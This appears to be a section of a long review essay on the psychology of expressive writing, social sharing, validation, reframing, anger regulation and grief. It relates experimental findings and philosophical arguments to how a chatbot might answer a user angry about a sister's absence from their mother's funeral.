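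*Expressive Writing Can Impede Emotional Recovery Following Marital Separation* (Sbarra, Boals and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 90 adults who had separated from their spouses about three months earlier on average. Each was randomly assigned to one of three writing tasks, done for 20 minutes on three consecutive days. One group wrote about their deepest feelings, as is usual in expressive writing. Another told the story of their marriage with a beginning, a middle and an end, imagining the end if it had not yet happened. A comparison group recorded ordinary details of the day, such as when they woke and what they had for breakfast.

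Eight or nine months later, people who brooded, or who were searching for meaning in the separation, were less distressed if they had written about breakfast than if they had done either kind of emotional writing. The researchers had expected these people to benefit most from writing, especially from telling the story. People who didn't brood fared about the same whichever task they had done.

Sbarra's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Post-Divorce Journaling May Hinder Healing for Some*, is that people who brood already go over the event repeatedly, and an instruction to write about it makes them do so again. Timing may matter too. *It was a dark and stormy divorce*, a column from the same association, adds that the separation was still unfolding and that many people who search for meaning in such events never find it. A long, failed search could leave them feeling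 worse than not searching at all.

The experiment had no group that wrote nothing, so it can't show how much of the gap came from harm done by the emotional writing and how much from a benefit of the daily record. Sbarra thinks the record may have helped brooders get back into everyday life, and doesn't regard this as avoidance. The finding also needs repeating, because each group had only about 30 people and not all of them were brooders. But it is a serious warning against assuming that anyone in distress should explore their feelings in depth. Someone with a strong need to make sense of an event could also be the least likely to gain from another attempt.

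### What carries over to a chatbot

Someone who types about a feeling to a chatbot is also putting it into words, usually alone and without a human reader, which could make it easier to be frank. Pennebaker, Hughes and O'Heeron (1987), in *The Psychophysiology of Confession*, asked students to talk about a traumatic event, either alone into a tape recorder or to a silent listener behind a curtain. The listener's presence held people back. A chatbot may inhibit users less if they don't think of it as a person, though the experiment did not involve chatbots.

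However, a chat lacks most of what makes expressive writing demanding. The message about the sister is 47 words long and contains no causal or insight words. Students in the 1986 experiment who wrote about both events and feelings averaged 340 words per session. After a sentence like "I keep crying about it", they had to work out what came next, because nobody was going to answer. A chatbot replies within seconds, and a comforting reply may end the user's search for words just as it begins. The chatbot may also supply the words itself. If it tells the user that they sound resentful, they may accept the label and never notice that they miss their mother. Both risks are inferences from how the two activities differ.

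Chatbots that ask questions may affect people differently from those that offer comfort. *Actor's Note* (2026) compared 159 journal entries that actors wrote with the help of AI-generated questions with 212 that they wrote freely. With the questions, the actors started writing after an average of 142 seconds, compared with 228 without them, and used more emotion words, especially negative ones. Their entries were no shorter. The actors were exploring characters they were going to play, so the study is not evidence about recovery, but it suggests that an AI system can prompt writing without making it shorter. Designers can also limit what the system contributes. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of gratitude writing, distinguishes AI that adds its own sentences to the text from AI that only asks open questions.

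The most direct comparison of chatbots and journaling so far does not settle whether chatbots lead people to stop working through their feelings early. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that people were happier just after talking to a chatbot than after journaling, but the journal entries took about a minute and averaged 12 words. Proper expressive writing would probably have left people even less happy right afterward, since it tends to lower mood at first. A fairer test would give both groups the same amount of time over several days and check months later how much the events they described still troubled them.

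Sbarra's results are another reason for a chatbot to be cautious about asking "what hurts most?" night after night. It could first ask how often the user has gone over the funeral. If they already brood over it, asking about their plans for tomorrow might be more useful, although no one has tested that reply in a chatbot.

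## What does a listener's reply change?

Expressive writing gets no reply, but most people who are upset tell someone. The psychologist Bernard Rimé, who has studied these conversations since the 1980s, theorizes that talking about an emotion doesn't make it fade. In his theory, a comforting listener brings relief, but recovery requires seeing the event differently. A few experiments support this, though they were short and mostly studied reactions to films. Studies of validation suggest that a new view may help less if the listener seems to dismiss the feeling.

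### Why talking is not enough

People share 80% to 95% of their emotional experiences with someone, according to Rimé, Paez and colleagues in *The Social Sharing of Emotions in Interpersonal and in Collective Situations*. They usually start on the same day and tell several people. In a survey of 1,024 people reported by Zech, Rimé and Nils (2004) in *Social Sharing of Emotion, Emotional Recovery, and Interpersonal Aspects*, 89% agreed that talking about an emotional experience brings relief.

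Rimé's group found little sign that talking about an emotional event speeds recovery from it. In many questionnaire studies, the researchers asked people how intense an emotion had been at first and how intense it was when they recalled the event later. People who had talked about the event more had generally not recovered more. Events that people had kept secret were no more upsetting later than events they had shared.

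These comparisons could hide a benefit if people talk most about the events they find hardest to get over, so the group also ran experiments. In one, 127 psychology students each interviewed someone about a recent upsetting event, focusing on the facts, the feelings, the meaning of the event or nothing in particular. A week later, the type of interview had made no difference to how much the event still affected people. In other experiments, people who talked about an upsetting event recovered no better than people who talked about something unemotional.

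Participants still said that talking had helped. The same thing happens with psychological debriefing, in which survivors of a disaster meet soon afterwards to describe in detail what happened to them. Rimé and colleagues cite reviews of controlled trials which found that debriefing doesn't reduce symptoms of trauma, and some trials found harm. Yet people who took part generally called it useful. People's ratings of a conversation with a friend or a chatbot are therefore a poor measure of recovery.

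*Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) explains why the emotion comes back. Negative emotions occur when an event conflicts with what a person wants or expects. The person remembers the event together with their interpretation of it, and if that interpretation stays the same, recalling the event produces the emotion again. A blocked goal or contradicted belief can also keep bringing the event to mind.

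For the anger to stop, the meaning of the event has to change, as in Foa and Kozak's theory of fear. As long as the user believes that their sister didn't care, her texts can make them angry, however many people have comforted them. Comfort can ease the loneliness and insecurity that come with the anger, which is why people feel better after talking.

Ordinary conversations seldom give people a new view of an upsetting event. Soon after the event, people tend to stand by their first interpretation and mostly want comfort and understanding. Listeners tend to talk less and to touch or hug more when the event is more intense. They may also misjudge what people want. In the first experiment in *I hear you (not)* (2018), people described a worry to a camera as if they were calling a friend. Those told to seek comfort expressed more emotion, while those told to seek another perspective said more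 about how they saw the situation. In two further experiments, listeners assumed that speakers mainly wanted comfort, whichever kind of support they were seeking.

### Friends who comforted and friends who reframed

Nils and Rimé tested the theory by controlling how listeners replied. They asked 89 psychology students to each bring someone close to them, usually a friend but sometimes a partner or sibling. The companion watched a nine-and-a-half-minute film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps, then talked about it with the student for five to ten minutes.

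While the film was running, the researchers gave the student written instructions for the conversation. They asked some students to be comforting by listening, showing sympathy and expressing understanding, and the others to stay emotionally neutral. Half of each group also offered a more positive way to think about the film, explaining that such pictures had helped to change laws on child abuse, close the cattle markets and bring Nazis to trial at Nuremberg, and that people are also capable of great good. The other half gave no opinion.

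After the conversation, the viewers rated how upset they were on a scale from 1 to 10. Two days later, 81 of them came back, watched the film again and gave another rating.

| How the listener replied | Upset after the conversation | Upset after seeing the film again |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting, with reframing | 6.50 | 6.09 |
| Comforting, without reframing | 7.55 | 7.15 |
| Neutral, with reframing | 5.82 | 5.30 |
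| Neutral, without reframing | 6.65 | 7.02 |

Viewers whose friends had reframed the film were less upset right after the conversation (6.17 against 7.10, *p* < 0.05). The difference grew to about 0.6 standard deviations after the second viewing (5.70 against 7.08, *p* < 0.01). These viewers also reported less negative emotion on a separate five-point scale (2.24 against 2.55, *p* < 0.05) and had a better opinion of human nature.

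Viewers with comforting friends were at first more upset by the film than viewers with neutral friends (7.01 against 6.23, *p* < 0.05), but they felt closer to their friend (6.46 against 5.95 out of 7) and less lonely. None of these differences was significant two days later, though comforted viewers still tended to rate the conversation as more helpful (4.51 against 3.96 out of 7, *p* < 0.10). The relief in this experiment therefore came from feeling close to someone, while the film remained just as upsetting.

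Comfort didn't significantly weaken the effect of reframing, and viewers who received both also felt the closeness. However, each group had only 20 to 23 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate conflict between comfort and reframing.

The experiment has other limits. Everyone talked to a friend, so it can't show whether comfort is better than no conversation. Some viewers may have repeated the hopeful view they had just heard without believing it, although that is less likely to explain their ratings two days later. The film was about other people's suffering. Someone whose sister missed their mother's funeral has more reason to hold on to their first interpretation, and their listener has no list of true, consoling facts prepared by researchers.

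When reframing, even the neutral listeners were instructed to validate the viewer's feelings as "completely normal and legitimate" before offering another view, so the experiment doesn't support replies that skip over the feeling. The reframing also didn't excuse anyone, since part of its message was that guilty people had faced trial. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for replies that try to smooth over a conflict by asking an aggrieved person to see the other side.

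### Do other experiments agree?

Lepore and colleagues reported a similar result in 2004, in experiments with 261 female students in the United States and Spain. The students watched a dramatisation of a real gang rape on two separate days. After the first viewing, some talked to a listener who validated their reactions, and others talked to one who challenged their reactions by offering a more hopeful perspective. A third group talked alone, and a fourth didn't talk. According to Nils and Rimé, only the students with the challenging listener recovered better than those who hadn't talked.

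Two earlier film experiments fit the theory less well. Mendolia and Kleck (1993) and Lepore, Ragan and Jones (2000) found that people who had talked about a film felt better after a second viewing than people who had only watched it. This suggests that talking can sometimes help even without a challenging listener. Perhaps some people arrived at a new view while talking, as people sometimes seem to do while writing.

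In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, Batenburg and Das (2014) tested something closer to a conversation with a chatbot. They asked 115 people, mostly students, to write for 15 minutes about a stressful event in their own lives. About half explored their deepest emotions, and the rest looked for positive as well as negative consequences. Some then saw one of two short automated replies, presented as coming from another participant. The comforting reply said that the reader recognised a lot in the story and understood how it must have felt. The reappraising reply admired how the writer had dealt with the event and said that the writer would know better what to do next time. The remaining participants got no reply.

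Among people who had written about their emotions, those who received the reappraising reply reported the least negative emotion, averaging 1.64 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.35 after the comforting reply and 2.19 after no reply. The last two averages did not differ significantly, although the researchers had expected comfort to suit this group best. Participants found the two replies equally supportive, so their opinions again didn't match the effect on their emotions. Among people who had already looked for positive consequences, the reply made no difference.

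These results come from about 18 people per group and one example of each kind of reply. The reappraising reply contained a compliment, which may have cheered people up without changing how they saw the event. The researchers measured emotions only once, straight afterwards, so they couldn't assess recovery. They did show that a stock message on a screen can help, at least when people believe that a person wrote it. *Support provision in a digitalized world* (Pauw, 2023), a review that includes conversations with virtual agents, concludes that the effects of sharing an emotion depend on how responsive the listener is, whatever the channel.

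In daily life, talking may mainly benefit the relationship. Rauers and Riediger (2022), in *Ease of Mind or Ties That Bind*, asked 100 couples to report on their mood and conversations as they went about their lives. Telling a partner about a daily hassle had both good and bad effects on mood, but it predicted how close the partners felt. A person who confides only in a chatbot may miss out on some of that closeness with other people.

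### What validation adds

Listeners often offer comfort and validation in the same sentence, and the experiments so far mostly treat them as one thing. Validation has a more specific role in dialectical behaviour therapy, which Marsha Linehan developed for people with severe difficulty managing emotions. Therapists use it alongside efforts to change, not as a substitute for them.

Linehan described six levels of validation. A therapist can pay attention, reflect back what the person has said, or put into words what they have left unsaid. The therapist can also attribute a reaction to the person's history or to present circumstances, and can treat the person as an equal rather than as fragile. "Of course you're angry, after burying your mother without your sister there" attributes the anger to circumstances. "I'm so sorry" is kind, but it doesn't show that the listener has understood anything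 specific.

Shenk and Fruzzetti (2011) compared the effects of validating and invalidating replies on students doing stressful arithmetic. According to the summary in *The who and what of validation* (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022), students who received invalidating replies became more distressed and their heart rates rose. Those who received validating ones showed no significant change in negative feeling, and their heart rates fell. But comparing the two doesn't show whether validation helped or invalidation did harm.

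In *The Power of Invalidating Communication*, Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues added a group that received no reply. They gave 90 volunteers three rounds of arithmetic that was impossible to finish in time, and after each round asked how they felt. An experimenter told some volunteers that "lots of people have said that they felt that way" and told others that they shouldn't be so stressed. The group that received no reply typed their feelings into an online form.

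Mood, heart rate and feelings of safety were no better in the validated group than in the group that got no reply. The invalidated group felt less safe than the other two, and their heart rates rose by comparison. Eight of the ten people who didn't want to take part again were from the invalidated group. On mood, the group that got no reply fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either. Avoiding invalidation seems to matter more than adding validation, at least for healthy people doing arithmetic.

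People may benefit more when they are describing something personal. Ohio State University's *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* (2020) describes three experiments in which 307 students told a researcher about a time when they had been very angry. The researcher either validated the anger, with replies like "Of course you'd be angry about that", or questioned why the event would make them so angry. Only the validated students regained their positive emotions. Negative emotions didn't differ significantly between the groups. Validation may therefore put people in a better state to think about their anger while leaving it much as it was. The psychologist Jennifer Cheavens, who led the work, argues that people who feel understood can take in feedback on how they might change.

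Simply telling people that others feel the same way may not make them feel better. Kuo and colleagues asked 126 students to imagine being rejected, then showed them a computer message saying that either 90% or only 10% of others had reported the same strongest emotion. The 90% message was meant to validate the emotion, but it did not significantly change how people felt overall. People felt better after the 10% message, which was meant to invalidate the emotion, perhaps because it surprised or interested them. Among people who found emotions hard to manage, the validating message was more helpful for those who felt sad or ashamed and less helpful for those who felt afraid.

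### When comfort turns into co-rumination

Comfort could become a problem when two people keep returning to the same grievance, a pattern called co-rumination, which Amanda Rose described in a 2002 study of schoolchildren's friendships. Rose, Carlson and Waller (2007), cited in *I hear you (not)*, found that co-rumination predicts better friendships but also more depression.

Rimé's theory may explain both. Each conversation brings the friends closer and makes them feel better for a while, which gives them little reason to stop. But the upset friend still sees the event the same way, so the emotion and the wish to talk return. This may not be the whole explanation. Young people who are becoming depressed probably have more problems to discuss, and a close friend is the natural person to discuss them with.

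A comforting reply doesn't have to lead to this. A listener who says "you don't have to settle any of this tonight" may end the conversation, while one who asks for every detail of the sister's behaviour keeps it going. A friend will eventually get tired or want to change the subject, but a chatbot can continue for as long as the user does.

### Which should come first?

Nils and Rimé suggest that comfort may suit people best just after an event, when they want it and aren't ready to change their minds, and that reframing may work better later. They didn't test this, and in their experiment reframing worked within minutes of the film, although the viewers had little at stake. Batenburg and Das also found that reframing helped without any comfort beforehand, but about two-thirds of their participants wrote about events from at least roughly a year earlier. Neither experiment shows how someone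 recently bereaved would respond to reframing.

There is some reason to think that users might take an early reframing badly. Greville-Harris and colleagues describe patients with unexplained symptoms whose well-meaning doctors assure them that nothing is seriously wrong. These patients can feel that nobody has listened, and some describe their symptoms at greater length so that the doctor will take them seriously. A user who is told too soon that their sister may have been grieving in her own way might similarly make a stronger case against her, and end up more convinced of the interpretation that the reframing was meant to weaken.

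Other researchers also recommend combining the two. According to work by Xi Tian and colleagues, which Reynolds (2020) describes in *When a friend is upset, validating their feelings*, the important thing is that the upset person feels validated, whether a friend offers advice or just listens. In *How to Improve Others' Emotions*, Jurkiewicz, McGarrigle and Oveis (2023) argue for offering a new interpretation while being responsive to the person. Kuo and colleagues suggest validating sadness or shame before challenging the thoughts behind it, particularly with people who find emotions hard to manage, but say this still needs testing in therapy.

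The evidence favours a short, specific validation followed by reframing, which means helping the person see the event differently. The case for including reframing is fairly good, since it did better than comfort alone in experiments by three separate groups, though none followed people for more than a few days. The case for putting validation first is weaker, because none of these experiments compared the two orders. It rests mainly on the harm that invalidating replies can do, and on a sentence of validation being easy to add and not having been shown to interfere with reframing. Waiting days or weeks before reframing a fresh loss is a reasonable precaution, but so far only theory supports it.

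A chatbot could first say why the user's anger at their sister makes sense, then ask what her absence meant to them. Any new way of seeing the situation should be based on what the user has said, because the chatbot doesn't know why the sister stayed away. For example, it could point out that the user was there for their mother even though the sister wasn't. Like the reframing in the film experiment, this offers some consolation without excusing anyone.

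## Should anger and resentment be calmed?

A chatbot that tells an angry user to calm down or see the other side may be asking them to excuse someone who wronged them. Anger is unpleasant and sometimes leads to violence, so there is good reason to reduce it. But it is also how people react to being wronged, and someone who stops being angry may stop trying to put things right. There is fairly good evidence for calming the body, but much weaker evidence for talking people out of their complaint.

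### Does calming down work?

*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Some tested activities that calm the body, such as slow breathing, meditation and muscle relaxation, and others tested activities that excite it, such as jogging or hitting a punching bag.

The comparison comes from Schachter and Singer's 1962 theory that an emotion has two parts, bodily arousal and the label a person gives it. Someone whose heart is pounding looks for the cause, finds an insult and feels angry. In principle, people can reduce anger by calming the body or changing the label. Kjærvik and Bushman focused on the body because earlier meta-analyses had already found that cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on the label, reduces anger.

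They reported results as *g*, which is very similar to *d*. Here a negative number means less anger, hostility or aggression.

| Activity and circumstances | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All calming activities | −0.63 | −0.82 to −0.43 |
| Calming, people not provoked beforehand | −0.68 | −0.90 to −0.46 |
| Calming, people provoked beforehand | −0.22 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
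| Calming, led by a digital device | −0.40 | −0.50 to −0.30 |
| All arousing activities | −0.02 | −0.13 to 0.09 |
| Jogging | 0.71 | 0.07 to 1.42 |
| Ball sports | −0.36 | −0.67 to −0.05 |
| Punching or kicking an object | −0.13 | −0.30 to 0.03 |

In a simple comparison of two groups, an effect of −0.63 would mean that a random person from the calming group was less angry than a random person from the other group about 67% of the time. Arousing activities made no difference on average, but their effects varied a lot. Jogging seemed to make people angrier, while ball sports seemed to reduce anger, perhaps because they are fun.

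The overall figure provides little evidence about someone who has just read an infuriating text, because 265 of the 283 results that Kjærvik and Bushman sorted by provocation came from people whom the researchers had not provoked. Most of the evidence therefore concerns whether calming practices make people less angry in general. For provoked people, the effect was about a third as large and narrowly missed statistical significance, although Kjærvik and Bushman describe calming as effective for them too in their discussion. The programmes also averaged about 13 sessions over eight weeks. Those with more sessions did no better, but "breathe out slowly a few times" is still a much smaller intervention than most of these studies tested.

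It is also unclear what the participants' ratings show. The effect was −0.68 when people rated themselves but a nonsignificant −0.10 when parents, teachers or other people rated them. People who have taken an anger management course may expect to feel less angry, or may feel calmer without behaving very differently. Still, the result for digital devices suggests that a person doesn't have to lead the exercise, so a chatbot could plausibly do it.

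### Does venting work?

Many people believe that anger builds up like pressure in a boiler and that they need to let it out. Breuer and Freud gave this idea its best-known form in the 1890s, when they argued that an injured person could get rid of the emotion through an adequate reaction such as revenge. Psychologists call the supposed release catharsis.

In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?*, Bushman (2002) tested whether venting increases or reduces anger in a study of 600 students. Each student wrote a short essay on abortion and got it back with terrible marks and the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!", supposedly from another student. A third then hit a punching bag while thinking about this critic, whose photograph they could see on a screen. Another third hit the bag while thinking about getting fit. The rest sat quietly for two minutes.

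Students who had thought about the critic averaged 29.8 on an anger scale from 15 to 75, compared with 27.3 for those who had thought about fitness and 26.3 for those who had sat still. The differences were small (*d* of 0.22 and 0.31) but opposite to what catharsis theory predicts. In a game where students could blast the critic with noise, those who had thought about the critic were also more aggressive than those who had sat still. Physical exertion can't easily explain this, because students who had thought about fitness hit the bag more often.

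Bushman also describes an experiment by Rusting and Nolen-Hoeksema that is closer to a chatbot conversation. Students imagined that a professor had treated them unfairly. Those who then wrote about their emotions and themselves for 20 minutes were angrier than those who wrote about neutral things such as the layout of the local post office. A chatbot that keeps asking an angry user about their feelings might have the same effect.

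This evidence doesn't show that telling someone about a grievance is useless. Kjærvik and Bushman compared activities such as breathing and jogging, and Bushman's students hit a bag alone, with nobody to listen or help them decide what to do. Their critic didn't exist, so they had no relationship to repair. The Ohio State students, whose listener validated their anger, at least regained their positive emotions.

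Whom an angry person talks to may also matter. In a 1977 review that Bushman cites, Geen and Quanty concluded that expressing anger can reduce bodily arousal if people direct it at the person who provoked them and don't expect retaliation. Directing it at a substitute did not reduce arousal, and expressing anger did not make people less aggressive in either case. Someone furious with the sister can safely express it to a chatbot, but the chatbot is a substitute for her.

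### When anger fits what happened

The experiments measure success by how far anger falls. Many philosophers object that this leaves out whether the person is right to be angry.

P. F. Strawson argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that resentment is a reaction to another person's ill will or indifference. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but only the contempt gives me reason to resent them. When I resent someone, I am therefore treating them as a responsible person who owed me better. Strawson contrasted this with the objective attitude, in which we see someone as a problem to manage or treat. A listener who only tries to calm an angry friend may be taking this attitude towards the friend.

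Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, develops a fuller argument, which starts from a debate in Cambridge in 1965 between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley. Buckley largely accepted Baldwin's account of how America had treated black people, but asked what good anger about it would do them. Srinivasan calls this the counterproductivity critique and grants, for the sake of argument, that anger generally makes things worse. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

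1. To be angry about something is to see it as a moral violation, whereas someone who is merely disappointed only wishes that it had gone differently.
2. Anger is therefore apt, meaning that it fits the facts, only if there really was a violation. The person must also know about the violation, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it.
3. The consequences of being angry have no bearing on these conditions, so anger can be both apt and harmful to the angry person.
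4. Apt anger is valuable in itself, as a way of appreciating that something is wrong, much as a person can appreciate a painting beyond knowing that it is good. It also calls on other people to recognise the wrong.
5. Someone who gives up apt anger because it is unhelpful therefore gives up something of value. Anyone who tells them to do so has to explain why the practical reasons should win.
6. It is a further injustice that victims of oppression so often have to choose between apt anger and improving their situation. Srinivasan calls this affective injustice.

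The third step is most persuasive for everyday quarrels. Srinivasan imagines an unfaithful lover who says their partner shouldn't be angry, because anger will only make the lover cheat more. This might be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, and most people would take it as a second insult.

The fourth step is easier to doubt. A sceptic could say that someone who knows what is wrong and acts well lacks nothing if they feel no anger. Srinivasan replies that this scepticism would also count against the value of beauty or knowledge. That reply will convince people who already think such things are valuable in themselves, but it doesn't show that anger is too. *Reframing Affective Injustice*, a reply to Srinivasan, accepts that anger may be permissible and even useful but doubts that it can be apt, because it can easily lead someone astray even in a good cause.

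The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raises another objection, that anger includes a wish to see the offender suffer. If so, it is hard to see how anger could be apt. Srinivasan answers that people often want a friend who has betrayed them to understand the pain they caused, which is different from wanting the friend to be physically injured. The user in the funeral example probably wants this kind of understanding from the sister.

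Srinivasan allows that giving up apt anger may sometimes be worth the sacrifice. The conditions in the second step limit what a chatbot can say. It doesn't know why the sister missed the funeral, so it can't tell the user that their anger is apt. It can say that missing a parent's funeral for an ordinary week at work would be a real wrong, and it can avoid suggesting that the anger is a mistake because it might spoil the holiday.

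### Ways of getting rid of anger and what they cost

In *Anger, Affective Injustice and Emotion Regulation*, Archer and Mills ask how someone who had agreed to give up apt anger would do it. They go through the families of strategies in Gross's process model and find a problem with each when victims of oppression use it.

A person subjected to racist remarks can avoid the colleagues who make them, but then misses conversations in which they might have changed something. A woman who stops listening whenever colleagues make sexist jokes may never learn which of them she should avoid being alone with. Reappraisal could lead someone to decide that they weren't really harassed. Viewing the event from a distance can weaken the complaint from "you wronged me" to "a wrong took place". Archer and Mills also reject hiding the anger, because of its effects on health and wellbeing. They conclude that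 the ways victims can regulate their anger either make oppression harder to fight or are likely to harm the victims.

The choice is probably less stark than this. Much of the evidence that hiding emotions harms people over the long term is correlational, and some kinds of reappraisal still let a person judge that they were wronged. Archer and Mills mention drink, drugs, food and sport as forms of response modulation but discuss only suppression in detail. They say they know of no harm in counting to ten before expressing anger, and suggest that this regulates communication more than emotion. Slow breathing is also a form of response modulation, and it doesn't require a person to ignore the wrong or hide what they feel.

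The drawbacks of reappraisal are better documented. *Reappraisal Reconsidered* (Ford and Troy, 2019) reviews studies showing that it often fails. In laboratory tests, between a third and a half of participants felt worse when they tried it than when they responded naturally. In a diary study, nearly half of those who tried it during their most stressful events of the day rated their success below the midpoint of the scale. Reappraisal also works less well in intense situations.

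Reappraisal can also leave people worse off when it succeeds. In an economic game described by Ford and Troy, people who used it to reduce emotions such as moral outrage accepted more unfair offers. Accepting could be sensible with a stranger they will never meet again, since a poor offer may be better than nothing, but it could encourage someone they deal with regularly to keep making poor offers. In another study, reappraisal predicted worse psychological health among people whose stressful situations were relatively controllable. Ford and Troy suggest that negative emotions motivate people to improve such situations. They also warn that people who play down a partner's aggression may be more likely to stay in an abusive relationship.

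### Feeling better and doing less

The largest body of evidence on this trade-off comes from politics. In *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, Ford, Feinberg and colleagues (2019) studied 1,552 people in six samples who had voted for Hillary Clinton, and asked them about actions such as protesting, donating and volunteering.

Among the 140 Berkeley students in the first sample, those who had used reappraisal more since the election had taken less political action (standardised coefficient −0.27). In the second sample, people who had used it more planned to take less action over the following weeks (−0.15). When the researchers contacted 145 of them again in January, the link between reappraisal and the action they had actually taken was weaker (−0.09). It was not significant on the standard test, but it was on a test better suited to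 data in which many people take no action.

People in two further samples watched three minutes of news footage of Donald Trump. Those who reappraised it more successfully felt less negative emotion and planned less political action (−0.28 and −0.22). But the drop in emotion accounted for only a small part of the link with planned action, about −0.06 in one sample and −0.03 in the other. People who already care less about politics may find it easier to view the news calmly, although the link remained when the researchers accounted for how strongly people identified as liberal or conservative.

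In the last two samples, the researchers randomly assigned people to reappraise the footage or respond naturally. They report that reappraisal reduced negative emotion, and that this reduction accounted for weaker intentions to act. This is better evidence of cause, but an indirect effect doesn't by itself show that the reappraisal group planned less action overall.

In *The political is personal*, Ford, Feinberg and colleagues (2023) tracked daily reactions to politics in 198 people for two weeks and 811 people for three weeks. Political events upset people and made them want to act. Those who managed their emotions well through reappraisal or distraction had greater wellbeing but less motivation to take action. Two experiments, with 922 and 1,277 people, supported the main findings.

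Accepting emotions seemed to avoid the trade-off. According to the preprint of this research, quoted by Nieman Lab, people who accepted their emotions without trying to change them had greater wellbeing and were no less politically active. This finding comes from the larger diary study, so it doesn't show that acceptance caused either result. If the finding holds up, it supports chatbot replies that treat the user's anger as reasonable over replies that try to replace it with a milder feeling.

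It is also uncertain how well these findings apply to private quarrels. One more person at a protest makes little difference, but the user may be the only person who can raise the funeral with the sister. Losing the motivation to act could therefore matter more in a family than in politics. But the user also has to live with the consequences of raising it, and anger could lead them to do something harmful, such as sending an angry text at midnight.

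### Forgiveness and open conflict between partners

Research on couples is closer to the user's situation. *The Doormat Effect* (Luchies et al., 2010) reports four studies of how forgiving affects the person who forgives. The first followed married people through their first five years together. Forgiving a spouse was better for their self-respect when the spouse was agreeable and worse when the spouse was not. In two experiments and another long-term study, people who forgave had more self-respect and a clearer sense of who they were if the offender had made amends, and less of both if the offender had not.

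These results count against advising everyone to forgive, and they suggest that a chatbot should first find out what the other person has done since. In the funeral example, the sister has sent a message about potatoes but has not made amends. Mills (2019), in *Family Abuse and the Pressure to Forgive*, adds that people often confuse forgiveness with reconciliation. Relatives may urge a victim of abuse to forgive because they want to avoid blame or a family split, and this pressure can harm the victim further. Mills's argument is philosophical and includes no data on how often this happens. A chatbot that says "a peaceful holiday matters more than who was right" applies the same kind of pressure.

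Speaking directly about a problem can also do more good than it first seems to. Overall and colleagues (2009), in *Regulating Partners in Intimate Relationships*, filmed 61 couples discussing things they wanted to change about each other, then followed them for a year. Direct approaches, whether reasoning with a partner or blaming them and making demands, seemed relatively unsuccessful just after the conversation but predicted more change over the next 12 months. Gentle, indirect approaches, such as softening the complaint with humour or affection, were well received at the time but did not predict change. As with comfort after an upsetting film, people's immediate reactions were a poor guide to later results.

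In a 2017 review of research on conflict in couples, Overall and McNulty concluded that direct opposition can help when a problem is serious and the partner is able to change, but tends to do harm when the partner is too insecure or defensive to respond. Affection and validation work better for minor or unsolvable problems, but when a problem is serious, they may leave the partner thinking that nothing needs to change. A chatbot would need information about how serious the problem is and how the partner usually takes criticism, which it can get only from the user.

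### Calming down without dropping the complaint

The conflict-smoothing reply about the funeral begins with "Try to calm down before you answer her." This is advice to lower arousal, and the evidence modestly supports it. The next part of the reply, that a peaceful holiday matters more than who was right, is advice to give up the grievance, which research on breathing exercises doesn't support. In Schachter and Singer's terms, the user is being advised first to change their bodily arousal and then to change the label they give it. A person can calm down and still tell their sister the next morning that she should have been there.

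Srinivasan points out that some people can't separate their anger from shouting, because raising their voice is part of being angry. Calming down may also make people less likely to act. According to a study reported by PsyPost, people who felt political emotions more intensely in their bodies were more likely to vote, sign petitions or protest. Before starting a breathing exercise, a chatbot could ask the user to write down what they want from the sister, so that they still have a record of it once they are calm. This remedy is a guess and would need testing.

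How much the separation matters depends on the case. If a driver cuts in front of someone on the motorway and speeds off, anger may well be apt, since the driver put people at risk. But there is no relationship to protect and usually nobody to complain to, and still being furious at bedtime would be out of proportion. The person loses almost nothing by calming down, or by charitably guessing that the driver was rushing to hospital. Going over the incident in detail with a chatbot would probably keep the anger going, as thinking about the critic did for Bushman's students.

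A partner who keeps breaking promises is a different matter, because the problem will continue and the partner could probably do something about it. A user who finds a kind explanation for each broken promise may feel better each time and never ask for a change. Research on couples supports saying plainly what has to change, once the user is calm enough to listen to the answer. Forgiveness can wait until the partner has made amends. If the partner is easily hurt, or the promises are trivial, a gentler approach may work better. If the user is afraid of the partner, a chatbot shouldn't encourage a confrontation, because the studies of ordinary disagreements don't show that it would be safe.

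When a user has an abusive boss, the cases for and against calming their anger are both strong. The anger is apt if the boss behaves as the user describes, but showing it could lose the user their job. This resembles the conflict Srinivasan describes, and no reply can remove it. Staying composed in a meeting may be prudent, though it takes effort and doesn't lessen the anger. Persuading the user that the boss is merely under pressure would be a mistake, because they might then stop noticing the abuse or looking for a way out. A chatbot could suggest taking a few slow breaths before the meeting and writing a dated note afterward of what the boss said. It could then help the user work out whom to tell and whether to look for another job.

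## Does grief have to be worked through?

A user whose mother has died can't repair that loss as they might repair a quarrel with their sister. Most bereaved people recover without much visible struggle, and talking or writing about the death doesn't seem to speed this up. Therapists long taught that mourners must fully confront a loss before they can recover. If that were true, a chatbot that comforted a mourner might delay their recovery. Avoidance matters more for a minority whose grief doesn't ease, and they do better when a therapist helps them revisit the death.

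### The grief work hypothesis

Freud argued in *Mourning and Melancholia* (1917) that mourning is a kind of work, in which a person goes back over their memories of the dead and gradually gives up the attachment. The psychiatrists Erich Lindemann and John Bowlby developed this idea, which psychologists call the grief work hypothesis. It became the basis of most grief counselling. Bowlby wrote that a mourner has to endure, among other things, "the seemingly endless examination of how and why the loss occurred" (quoted in Stroebe, Stroebe and colleagues, *Does disclosure of emotions facilitate recovery from bereavement?*, 2002). On this view, someone who feels little after a death is only putting off their grief.

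In *The Myths of Coping With Loss*, Wortman and Silver (1989) compared common beliefs about grief with the best studies then available. In one study of 109 widows and widowers, only 35% were depressed a month after the death. If the others had been putting off their grief, many of them should have become depressed later. But of the 71 who weren't depressed at one month, only three were depressed at four months, and only one became depressed for the first time at 13 months. In another study, 94% of the widows who had shown little distress at one month still showed little two years later.

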